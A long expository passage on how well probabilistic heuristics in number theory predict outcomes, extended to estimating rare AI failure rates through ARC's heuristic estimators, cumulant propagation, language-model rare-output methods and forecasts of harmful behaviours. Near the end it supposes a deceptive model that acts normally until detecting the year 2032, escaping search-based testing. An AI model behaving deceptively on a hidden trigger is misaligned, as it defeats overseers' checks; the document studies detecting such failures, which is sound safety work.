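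A simple probabilistic heuristic treats each nonzero value of μ(n) as an independent coin toss. About 61% of whole numbers have no repeated prime factor, so the typical size of M(x) would be √(0.61x), or 0.78√x. Mertens's limit of √x would then fail for about one x in five. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) adds that a sum of n random signs reaches about √(2n log log n). The conjecture's failure is therefore no surprise, and the mistake was to extrapolate it from a table.

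The coin-toss model does not deserve full marks, though. Under it, the chance that Mertens's limit would hold all the way from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶ is only about one in three million. The real M(x) fluctuates much less than the model allows, for the same reason that primes are more regular than Cramér's random set. If no zero of the zeta function is repeated, M(x) is a sum of waves, one for each zero ρ above the real axis:

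$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{x}}\approx 2\sum_{\rho}\alpha\cos(\gamma\log x-\psi),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{|\rho\,\zeta'(\rho)|}$$

Here γ is the height of the zero and ψ is a fixed phase. The largest wave, from the zero at height 14.13, never exceeds 0.18. All the waves typically add up to about 0.17, so Mertens's limit is almost six times the typical size.

The limit still fails, because the sum of α over all zeros is infinite. If enough cosines are close to 1 at the same x, the waves add up to more than 1. Odlyzko and te Riele found such a point with an algorithm for finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *The Mertens conjecture* (te Riele, 2015) dates the first serious doubts much earlier, to 1942, when Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply infinitely many exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeros.

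Extrapolation from data failed again when it was used to estimate where the first violation lies. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune fitted a growth law to the peaks of M(x)/√x and estimated that the first violation is near e^(5.15 × 10²³). *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) proved that it lies below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), so the estimated exponent was at least 26,000 times too large. The computation behind the new bound took about half a day on one processor core.

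The weaker claim that M(x) never exceeds some constant multiple of √x is still open. Stieltjes said he had a proof but never published one, and most experts believe the claim is false, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021).

### Pólya's conjecture

The Liouville function λ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that the sum of λ(n) over all n up to x is never positive when x is at least 2. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958 without giving a specific counterexample. R. Sherman Lehman found one soon afterwards, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257.

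With random signs, L(x) would be a random walk, which is positive about half the time. This model also predicted that the conjecture would fail, but far earlier than it did. A coin-toss walk has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of staying at or below its starting point for 906 million steps.

The model leaves out a bias from perfect squares, which always have an even number of prime factors. This bias makes L(x) average about −0.68√x, though oscillations from the zeros of the zeta function occasionally lift the sum above zero. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011) derived both the bias and a positive share of counterexamples, measured on a logarithmic scale. The argument assumed the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and two other conjectures.

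Biases like this can delay a sign change until the numbers are very large. *Biases in prime factorizations and Liouville functions for arithmetic progressions* (2017) reports that a related sum first changes sign near 7 × 10¹³. Other exceptions come early. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1 in the running count, but they first fall behind at 26,861, a counterexample that *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) credits to John Leech.

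### Does li(x) always exceed the number of primes?

Carl Friedrich Gauss checked that π(x) is below li(x) for x up to 3 million and conjectured that it always is, according to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014). Computers have since confirmed the inequality for every x up to 10¹⁹. Littlewood nevertheless proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often.

Cramér's model would put the prime count above li(x) about half the time, so it again predicted such reversals but was wrong about when they happen. The correct account combines the bias from squares of primes with the waves from the zeros of the zeta function. In units of √x/log x, the bias is about 1 and the waves are typically about 0.21, so a reversal needs waves nearly five times their usual size. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that this happens for about 0.00000026 of all x on a logarithmic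 scale. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and that the heights of the zeros satisfy no whole-number relations.

Littlewood's proof did not show where the first reversal is. In 1933 Stanley Skewes derived an upper bound of 10^(10^(10^34)), assuming the Riemann hypothesis. *Prime Number Races* lists later improvements, from Lehman's 2 × 10¹¹⁶⁵ in 1966 to 1.3982 × 10³¹⁶ by Carter Bays and Richard Hudson in 1999. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* proves that the prime count exceeds li(x) for at least 10¹⁵⁴ consecutive integers near this last point. This may not be the first reversal, because *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025) lists earlier candidates, including ones near 10¹⁷⁶ and 10²⁹⁸.

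### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Hardy and Littlewood's 1923 paper also contains a conjecture that did not come from their method. The conjecture is that π(x + y) is at most π(x) + π(y), so no interval of length y contains more primes than the first y numbers. This seems plausible because primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Their evidence was that "an examination of the primes less than 200 suggests forcibly" that it holds. Caldwell reports that by 1974 John Selfridge and colleagues had verified it for intervals of length up to 500.

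In the early 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that this *second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture* contradicts the k-tuple conjecture from the same paper. Tony Forbes later found a specific pattern on which the two conflict. It consists of n − p and n + p for every prime p from 1,217 to 24,049, which makes 4,954 numbers within a width of 48,098. The pattern is admissible, so the k-tuple conjecture implies that all 4,954 are prime for infinitely many n. The second conjecture rules this out, because there are fewer than 4,954 primes up to 48,098.

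The surplus grows without limit for longer intervals. *Some Results on a Conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood* (2019) quotes Hensley and Richards's result that, if the k-tuple conjecture is true, some intervals of length m contain at least about π(m) + 0.69m/(log m)² primes for large m.

Most mathematicians expect the second conjecture to be the false one, but nobody has disproved it, and Hensley and Richards doubted that anyone would ever compute a counterexample. *On the Second Hardy-Littlewood Conjecture* (2025) points out that the inequality holds for large enough numbers if we multiply the right-hand side by 1 + ε, for any ε > 0, so any violation at large numbers must be small in relative terms.

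The same authors derived a formula by analysing remainders and made a guess by looking at a table. When the two were found to conflict, mathematicians kept the formula. A fair score should not count the guess against the formula.

### What to grade

A single mark of right or wrong hides too much, because a heuristic can succeed at one thing and fail at another. We should grade five things separately:

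- The constant is right if the ratio of the count to the prediction tends to 1. The twin prime formula passes every test so far. Artin's original density for base 5 fails.
- The second-order term is what remains when the constant is right but the count approaches it slowly. The formula for cubic fields has a proved constant and was still 27% too high at a discriminant of 10⁶.
- The residual should have the size that the heuristic's own randomness implies. Cramér's model gets the density of primes right but greatly overestimates their fluctuations.
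- Extremes, such as record gaps, depend on rare configurations that have almost no effect on averages, so a formula with an excellent constant can mislead us about them.
- Yes-or-no statements, such as whether infinitely many twin primes exist, are the weakest test. A heuristic can give the right answer for a poor reason, as the coin-toss model did for Mertens.

The grade should also apply to the heuristic as it stood before the data corrected it. Artin's conjecture now includes a factor of 20/19 for base 5, but Artin added it only after the Lehmers' counts did not match the original, so the 1927 version fails. Malle chose new frequencies for class groups because they matched the tables, so their agreement with those tables deserves little credit. Correctly predicting tables he had not seen would deserve more.

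A correction with no adjustable parameters is harder to score. Montgomery and Soundararajan worked out the term −2.415H after a measurement had surprised them, so they knew the answer they needed, but they had no way to tune the result. We can give their first formula a mediocre grade and treat the second as an explanation that we can test on new ranges.

The number of successes is also easy to inflate. Korevaar and te Riele compared the Hardy–Littlewood formula with counts of prime pairs for 2,500 different even gaps, but the predictions all came from the same formula, so many would fail together if it were wrong. They are better counted as a test of one method than as 2,500 independent guesses.

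### Survivors and repairs

The heuristics in textbooks are mostly the ones that worked. James Joseph Sylvester published a formula for the number of Goldbach representations in 1871, and Paul Stäckel published another in 1896. Both had the wrong constant, and few people other than historians of the subject have heard of either formula. Anyone who estimates the reliability of heuristics from famous formulas will miss such cases and overestimate it.

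Selection also makes a list of famous counterexamples as unrepresentative as a list of celebrated formulas. Mertens's and Pólya's conjectures are famous because they failed after so much apparent confirmation, while thousands of ordinary guesses that proved correct were never named.

A fairer sample would start from a list of problems compiled without regard to whether heuristics work on them. Christiano and colleagues come closest to this. They surveyed Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that more than 75% have a convincing probabilistic heuristic. About 6% of the problems are equations in whole numbers, where the heuristic argument compares the number of candidate solutions with the chance that each one works.

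The problems they could not handle were mostly non-elementary statements or ones where only a specialist could judge the argument. They believe an expert could raise the share above 90%, but they had no way to measure how often an equally convincing argument supports a false conclusion.

The survey's most serious limitation for scoring is that its problems are unsolved, so there are no answers to compare with the arguments. It also excludes refuted conjectures, which rules out the Mertens and Pólya conjectures. A method that produced a convincing argument for every statement, true or false, would score 100%.

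A better test would be to choose problems that mathematicians have already settled and ask people who do not know the answers to write a heuristic argument for each. Three-quarters of 105 is about 79 problems. Even if all 79 answers were right and the problems were independent, the data would be compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

### Why mathematicians believe unproved statements

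Mathematicians had strong opinions about these problems long before anyone proposed to score them. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains where such opinions come from. Following Pólya, Gowers argues that mathematicians update their beliefs roughly as Bayes's theorem prescribes. If a conjecture A implies a fact B, and B turns out to be true, then

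$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}.$$

How much a confirmed prediction supports a conjecture depends on how likely the prediction was to come true if the conjecture were false. If it would probably have come true anyway, it hardly supports the conjecture. For example, the prime number theorem makes it very likely that some two primes add up to 10,000,000, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, so finding such a pair is almost no evidence for the conjecture.

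Gowers distinguishes three levels of evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. The check of every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the weakest, because some patterns in number theory fail only at very large numbers. The philosopher Alan Baker concluded that such checks should add little to our confidence. The growth in the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes is better evidence, because it makes small numbers the most likely place for an exception. The strongest evidence is that the number of ways closely matches the prediction of the random model of the primes. That prediction is precise, so it could easily have failed, and the same model passes tests on twin primes and many other patterns.

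A mathematical statement is either true or false, so it is unclear what "probably true" means. Gowers interprets the probability as being about whether a reason exists. He uses the *no-coincidence principle*, which is that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have explanations. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, there would be some huge even number N for which N − p is not prime for any prime p below N. That would be an outrageous coincidence, so there would have to be a reason for it. Mathematicians have found no hint of one in centuries of work, so it probably does not exist.

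The argument works only when it would take a coincidence to make the statement false. Gowers illustrates this with the artificial conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. This fits all the data as well as Goldbach's conjecture does, but nobody believes it, because it is false if the primes keep behaving as usual.

Mertens's and Pólya's conjectures fail the same test. If the signs of μ(n) and λ(n) behave at all randomly, the conjectured bounds on their sums would hold forever only by coincidence, so the failure of those bounds needs no explanation. Anyone could have applied this test before the conjectures were disproved.

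The long run of agreement up to 10¹⁶ still seems to call for a reason, given its one-in-three-million chance under the coin-toss model. There is one, since the waves in M(x) are small. But it explains why the limit holds for a very long time, not why it should hold forever. Gowers has a similar example:

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}=262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

Someone who calculated this number to twelve decimal places would reasonably conclude that it is an integer. The same algebraic number theory that explains why it comes so close also shows that it is not an integer.

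### Replies to Gowers

DeDeo (2024) argues in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* that the no-coincidence principle should often fail. If NP differs from coNP, a standard assumption in complexity theory, many true logical statements have no short proof, and no efficient method can recognise them all. If a good reason corresponds to a short proof, many truths have no good reason. DeDeo suggests that the principle may work because mathematicians mostly encounter statements that do have reasons, and that relying on it may steer them away from the rest. This selection effect goes beyond the survival of famous formulas, since even a perfect record on the conjectures mathematicians choose to study would not show that heuristics work on arbitrary statements.

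DeDeo also offers the first reversal of π(x) and li(x) as an apparent counterexample, because nobody has found a reason for its exact location. This example is less convincing. DeDeo uses an old bound of e^(e^(e^79)), and the known bound is vastly smaller. The bias and the size of the waves already explain why the reversal comes so late. Its exact position depends on how many waves happen to line up, so it does not need a special reason.

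Another question is whether mathematicians' confidence is justified. According to nLab, Pólya cared about the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, not about subjective impressions. Paseau's *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (2023) examines the same problem using Goldbach's conjecture as a case study, including doubts about how much checked cases can support a general claim. Gowers offers no justification for the *no-miracle principle*, a slightly more general form of the no-coincidence principle, and calls it "rather mysterious".

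Scoring stated probabilities would help, but mathematicians rarely state them. Gowers did in 2023, when he gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. Odlyzko, who had computed many of the zeros, was agnostic because the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly. Alpöge's proof of November 2026 shows that the hypothesis is true, as Gowers expected, but one correct forecast is very little evidence of good calibration. A forecaster whose 90% statements come true only 60% of the time would also be right on most single occasions.

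### The grades

The table grades each prediction as it was before anyone used data to correct it. "Undecided" means the data fit the prediction but also fit quite different ones.

| Prediction | Graded on | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (x, x + 1), basic heuristic | Constant | Wrong | Infinitely many predicted, one exists |
| Twin primes, Hardy–Littlewood | Constant | Right so far | Off by 0.0000016% at 10¹⁸ |
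| Goldbach representations | Constant | Right so far | Off by at most 0.02% near 10¹² |
| Sums of three primes | Constant | Right | Vinogradov's theorem |
| Primes n² + 1, Bateman–Horn | Constant | Right so far | Off by 0.009% for n up to 10⁹ |
| Primitive root 5, Artin 1927 | Constant | Wrong | 37.4% predicted, 39.4% correct |
| Irreducible values of g³ + u | Constant | Wrong | 13.5 predicted at degree 4, none exist |
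| Class groups, Cohen–Martinet | Constant | Wrong for some families | Malle's tables, Bartel and Lenstra's proofs |
| Mersenne primes, simplest guess | Constant | Wrong | 4.6 expected, 52 known |
| Mersenne primes, Lenstra–Pomerance–Wagstaff | Constant | Undecided | 48.3 expected, 52 known |
| Wieferich primes | Constant | Undecided | 3.6 expected, 2 known |
| Sums of three cubes (3, 33 and 42) | Constant | Undecided | 9.9 expected, 5 known |
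| Cubic fields, main term only | Second-order term | Missing | 27% too high at 10⁶, 3% at 10¹¹ |
| 648n² + 162n + 1, original Bateman–Horn form | Second-order term | Missing | Off by 18.7% for n up to 10⁸ |
| Last digits of consecutive primes, equal shares | Second-order term | Missing | 18.1% repeats, 25% predicted |
| Twin primes, square-root size | Residual | Right so far | Scaled residual of −0.45 at 10¹⁸ |
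| All primes, Cramér's model | Residual | Too large | Real fluctuations are much smaller |
| Primes in short intervals, Cramér's model | Residual | Too large | Variance 2.5 times the measured value |
| Primes in short intervals, H log(N/H) | Residual | Roughly right | Variance 27% too high |
| Primes in every interval of length (log x)^A, Cramér's model | Extremes | Wrong | Maier's theorem |
| Largest prime gaps, about (log x)² | Extremes | Undecided | Constants of 1 and 1.1229 both fit |
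| Mertens's limit, from tables | Yes or no | Wrong | Disproved in 1985 |
| Pólya's conjecture | Yes or no | Wrong | Fails at 906,150,257 |
| π(x) always below li(x), from tables | Yes or no | Wrong | Fails near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, if not earlier |
| Second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, from tables | Yes or no | Probably wrong | Contradicts the k-tuple conjecture |

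## Heuristic estimators of AI failure rates and their results

Number theorists can usually check a heuristic by counting. For example, a computer can list billions of twin primes. Rare AI failures are much harder to count. Suppose one model does something dangerous once in a billion uses and another once in a trillion. Testing each on a million inputs will almost certainly reveal no failures from either. But a service with three billion requests a day would get about three failures a day from the first model and about one a year from the second.

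*Low-probability estimation* is the problem of estimating an AI failure rate that is too small to measure by sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Competing with sampling* why it wants to solve this problem. A "catastrophe detector" C, built from AI systems, would mark each output of a model M as 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The failure rate is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from some distribution. Developers would train the model to lower this average while searching for distributions that raise it. Each training step needs an estimate of the failure rate, which random testing cannot provide if failures are rare.

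Some simple questions can't be settled by sampling. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits, and no computer could try enough inputs to check whether some 256-bit input gives all zeros. If we presume that the inputs to each operation inside the function are independent, every output bit is 0 half the time, so a given input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Across all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the expected number that give all zeros is 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Christiano and colleagues use this example to show that the presumption of independence works outside number theory too.

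### The formal estimator

A program that verifies proofs takes a statement and a proposed proof, and it either accepts the proof or gives no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess:

$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n)$$

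An estimator of the number of twin primes might receive two arguments, first the basic heuristic and then the fact that x and x + 2 are both odd or both even. It should revise its estimate after the second. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known constant is that constant |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
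| Respect for proofs | A proof that X ≥ 0 yields an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument unrelated to X leaves its estimate unchanged |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument links X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

They know of no estimator that has all six. Simple candidates are easy to rule out. For example, an estimator could return the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and we can prove nothing else about them, this gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), which add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1, so their sum must be 1.

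The list does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with a default estimate of 0 for their sum. Proving that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. Learning that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the total to 90.5, and learning all twenty gives the true sum, 78. The initial estimate of 90 should not be predictably too high or too low.

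One possible requirement for a heuristic estimator is that its errors average zero over a whole family of problems, but this did not work well. For the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries, linear regression produced an estimator that met the requirement. It sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries were all positive, although the permanent of such a matrix must be positive. An estimator of AI failure rates could likewise be right on average over many models and still give an absurd answer for one of them.

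### A circuit that independence gets wrong

Christiano and colleagues suggest logical circuits as a simple place to study these estimators. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. Their example has three inputs, and its output is the XOR of two AND gates (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The following wiring reproduces their numbers:

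1. Let u = z₁ XOR z₃. This is 1 half the time.
2. Let a = u AND (z₁ OR z₂). The OR is 1 three-quarters of the time, so the estimate for a is ½ × ¾ = 3/8.
3. Let b = u AND (z₂ OR z₃), which also has an estimate of 3/8.
4. The output is a XOR b. If a and b are independent, it is 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64.

The true probability is 2/8, or 16/64, because only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give 1. Steps 1 to 3 are exact, so the whole error comes from step 4, which treats a and b as independent. Both depend on u, and they are both 1 for two of the eight inputs, or 16/64 of the time, instead of the 9/64 expected under independence. The chance that exactly one of them is 1 is 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the chance that both are, so replacing 9/64 with 16/64 lowers the result from 30/64 to the correct 16/64.

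This correction plays the same role as a local factor for twin primes, but we don't know in advance which pairs of gates matter. A circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs, and triples and larger groups can matter too. Christiano and colleagues constructed an estimator that accepts "advice" about which correlations to track, but it often returned impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1.

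### Cumulant propagation

*Cumulant propagation*, which tracks averages and correlations from layer to layer, is the method that has worked best so far on neural networks. *Cumulants* are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure asymmetry, including joint asymmetry between several variables. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution.

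Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to *multilayer perceptrons*, or MLPs. These are simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a function to each result. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The goal is to find the average output of one particular network over random inputs. If we track only means and covariances, the steps are as follows:

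1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and normally distributed. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all covariances are 0.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. Means μ become Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat the values as jointly normal, and compute the mean and variance of each output from one-dimensional integrals. For the covariance of two different neurons, multiply the old covariance by the average slope of the ReLU at each of them.
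4. Repeat for every layer. The mean at the end is the estimate.

For example, if two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 after ReLU. The average slope of ReLU is ½ here, since half the values are negative, so the new covariance is about 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact value for normal variables is 0.0258.

The slope shortcut is much worse for a neuron's variance, its covariance with itself. It gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error, so step 3 computes variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, their method no longer became more accurate as networks got wider.

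The heuristic step is to treat the values as jointly normal. Each neuron adds up many weakly related terms, so its distribution should be close to normal if the network is wide. More accurate versions also track cumulants from order 3 up to some order K. This resembles Tao's advanced heuristic, since the algorithm accounts for dependences up to order K and presumes there are none of higher order.

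### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width n and fixed depth, a heuristic estimator can match the error of sampling with about n times less computation. The theorem assumes random weights, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other activation functions.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. With 2 hidden layers, their best algorithms had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was about 10 to 100 times. With 8, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They conjecture that for L hidden layers the squared error is at most a constant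 times (L/n)^K, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The advantage is also smaller when measured by running time, because their code is inefficient.

They also tested the algorithm on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. The networks were 256 wide with 4 hidden layers. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs through the network. Sampling with that much computation gives little information about probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities about 100 times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million, below which it was hardly better than guessing zero.

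One alternative that came close estimated the mean and variance of the final value by sampling, then calculated the rare probability from a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues found that most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which have little effect on the average but a large effect far out in the tail. Similarly, Cramér's model gets the density of primes right but the number of primes in Maier's intervals wrong.

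Because the estimates vary smoothly with the weights, developers could train a network directly on them. Wu and colleagues did this to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every kind of network there is an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling when given a suitable explanation π of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve. ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions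 about the same network so that π cannot simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of this term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule of thumb that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Its example is the average of the Liouville function λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is the sum in Pólya's conjecture divided by 2³⁰. A sampling estimator evaluates λ at m random numbers and divides the total by m. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the values of λ are independent and average zero. Under that presumption, the m values are no evidence about the others, so it divides the total of the m values by 2³⁰.

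With a million samples, the sampling estimate would typically be off by about 0.001. The mechanistic estimate stays very close to zero, as does the true average, because the bias from perfect squares shifts the average by only about 0.00002 here. But if 55% of numbers had an even number of prime factors, sampling would quickly show it, while the mechanistic estimate would hardly change until someone supplied the reason.

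ARC therefore needs such reasons to exist. It relies on its own version of the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a network or circuit behaves in a way that is wildly unlikely under a good heuristic, some structure explains it. *Competing with sampling* considers a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Several gates may share inputs, as in the three-bit circuit, and the explanation can include this. Or only ten of the input bits may matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. That is about 10 combinations short of half, well within the standard deviation of 16 for fair coins, so it needs no reason. The explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can then check the combinations.

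DeDeo's objection to Gowers also applies here, because some networks might have a failure rate that no explanation of the allowed length accounts for. ARC has responded by looking for cases where the principle can be shown to hold, starting with random networks, which need no explanation.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) solved such a case for random half-spaces. The problem is to find how often a random vector has a nonnegative dot product with all of k random directions in a high-dimensional space. Each condition holds half the time, so the answer would be 2⁻ᵏ if the conditions were independent, but the directions are not exactly perpendicular, which creates small correlations. The algorithm approximates the conditions by a polynomial, multiplies in one condition at a time, and simplifies the result after each step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*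 extends the approach to counting solutions of random logic puzzles and estimating permanents of random matrices, with results competitive with sampling.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on the algorithms for random networks, with a $100,000 prize pool. According to AIcrowd, each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget used or by one half, whichever is larger. Lower scores are better. Entries can use any method, including sampling.

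AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the settings for both phases. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than the networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. Phase 2 used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The budget in each phase allows roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. If the conjectured error formula is right, Phase 2 suits cumulant propagation better, because its ratio of depth to width is one-eighth that of Phase 1.

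*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, shows how competitive improved sampling can be. It reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public networks. The raw error was about 2.7 times smaller, and the rest of the gain came from using only part of the budget. The entry runs a fixed set of input points through every network, arranged to give the exact average over a sphere of any polynomial of degree up to 5. Faster matrix multiplication lets more points fit into the budget. The entry uses the weights only to run the network, so by ARC's rule of thumb it is not mechanistic.

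We cannot infer from this which method is best. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, says the published methods are a heavily selected sample because the prizes for the best score reward secrecy. One entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than the entrant's own, and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. The organisers accepted Phase 2 entries until 17 October 2026, and award the score prizes only after rerunning the final entries on networks that no one has seen.

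### Rare outputs of language models

Results on random networks may not carry over to the models people use, because random networks do nothing useful. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two or four layers. They compared methods for estimating how often a model would rank a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next, given random inputs of a certain kind, such as computer code or Spanish text. They picked fragments with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model.

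"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two families of methods with plain sampling. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and gives them less weight to correct for this. If the search makes an input 100,000 times more common, each occurrence counts for 1/100,000. The other family extrapolates from the model's internal activations. One such method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent. It can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors.

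Importance sampling, which searches over inputs, gave the best estimates on the language models tested, followed by the activation methods and then plain sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, reports the same order and explains why ARC still prefers to look inside the model. Suppose a deceptive model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search can only account for a trigger that it finds, whereas future methods that analyze the model's internals could in principle detect the mechanism that responds to the date.

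### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach needs no access to the model's internals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate the probability, p, that each test query draws out a harmful answer. Some queries have a much higher p than others, and p can be estimated even when it is so small that the answer never appears in testing. They then use the largest values to forecast how large p will get among the many more queries the model will receive after release.

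The forecasting method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score, as in a Gumbel distribution. It fits a line to the highest test scores and extends it.

As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest p is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁹. About 1 query in 100 then reaches 10⁻⁹, and 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁶. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it goes from 9 to 6, then to 4, 2.7 and 1.8. The worst of a million queries should therefore have a p of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or a 1.7% chance of producing a behaviour that never appeared in testing.

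Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemicals and attempting to gain power. This is direct evidence from language models, and ARC's methods for random networks do not yet have any.

The reasoning is like Cramér's estimate of the largest prime gap, which also finds the point where the expected number of larger values falls to 1. It has the same weakness as extrapolating peaks from a table, which misled Kotnik and van de Lune about Mertens's conjecture. A straight line fitted to ordinary queries contains no information about a trigger unlike any of them, such as Hilton's date.

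### Trained networks and other obstacles

In 2025, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plans, and ARC drew attention to them on its own blog. The posts discuss the problems of finding explanations, low-probability estimation, and detecting unusual mechanisms. ARC has since made progress on low-probability estimation for random networks, but all three problems remain open for trained networks.

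Cumulant propagation relies on the weights having no special structure. Training creates structure, which can make the high-order correlations that the method ignores more important than the low-order ones. In the circuit example, someone had to notice that two gates share an input. For a trained network, ARC hopes to supply this kind of information as "advice". *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The estimator for random networks could then be adapted to that distribution.

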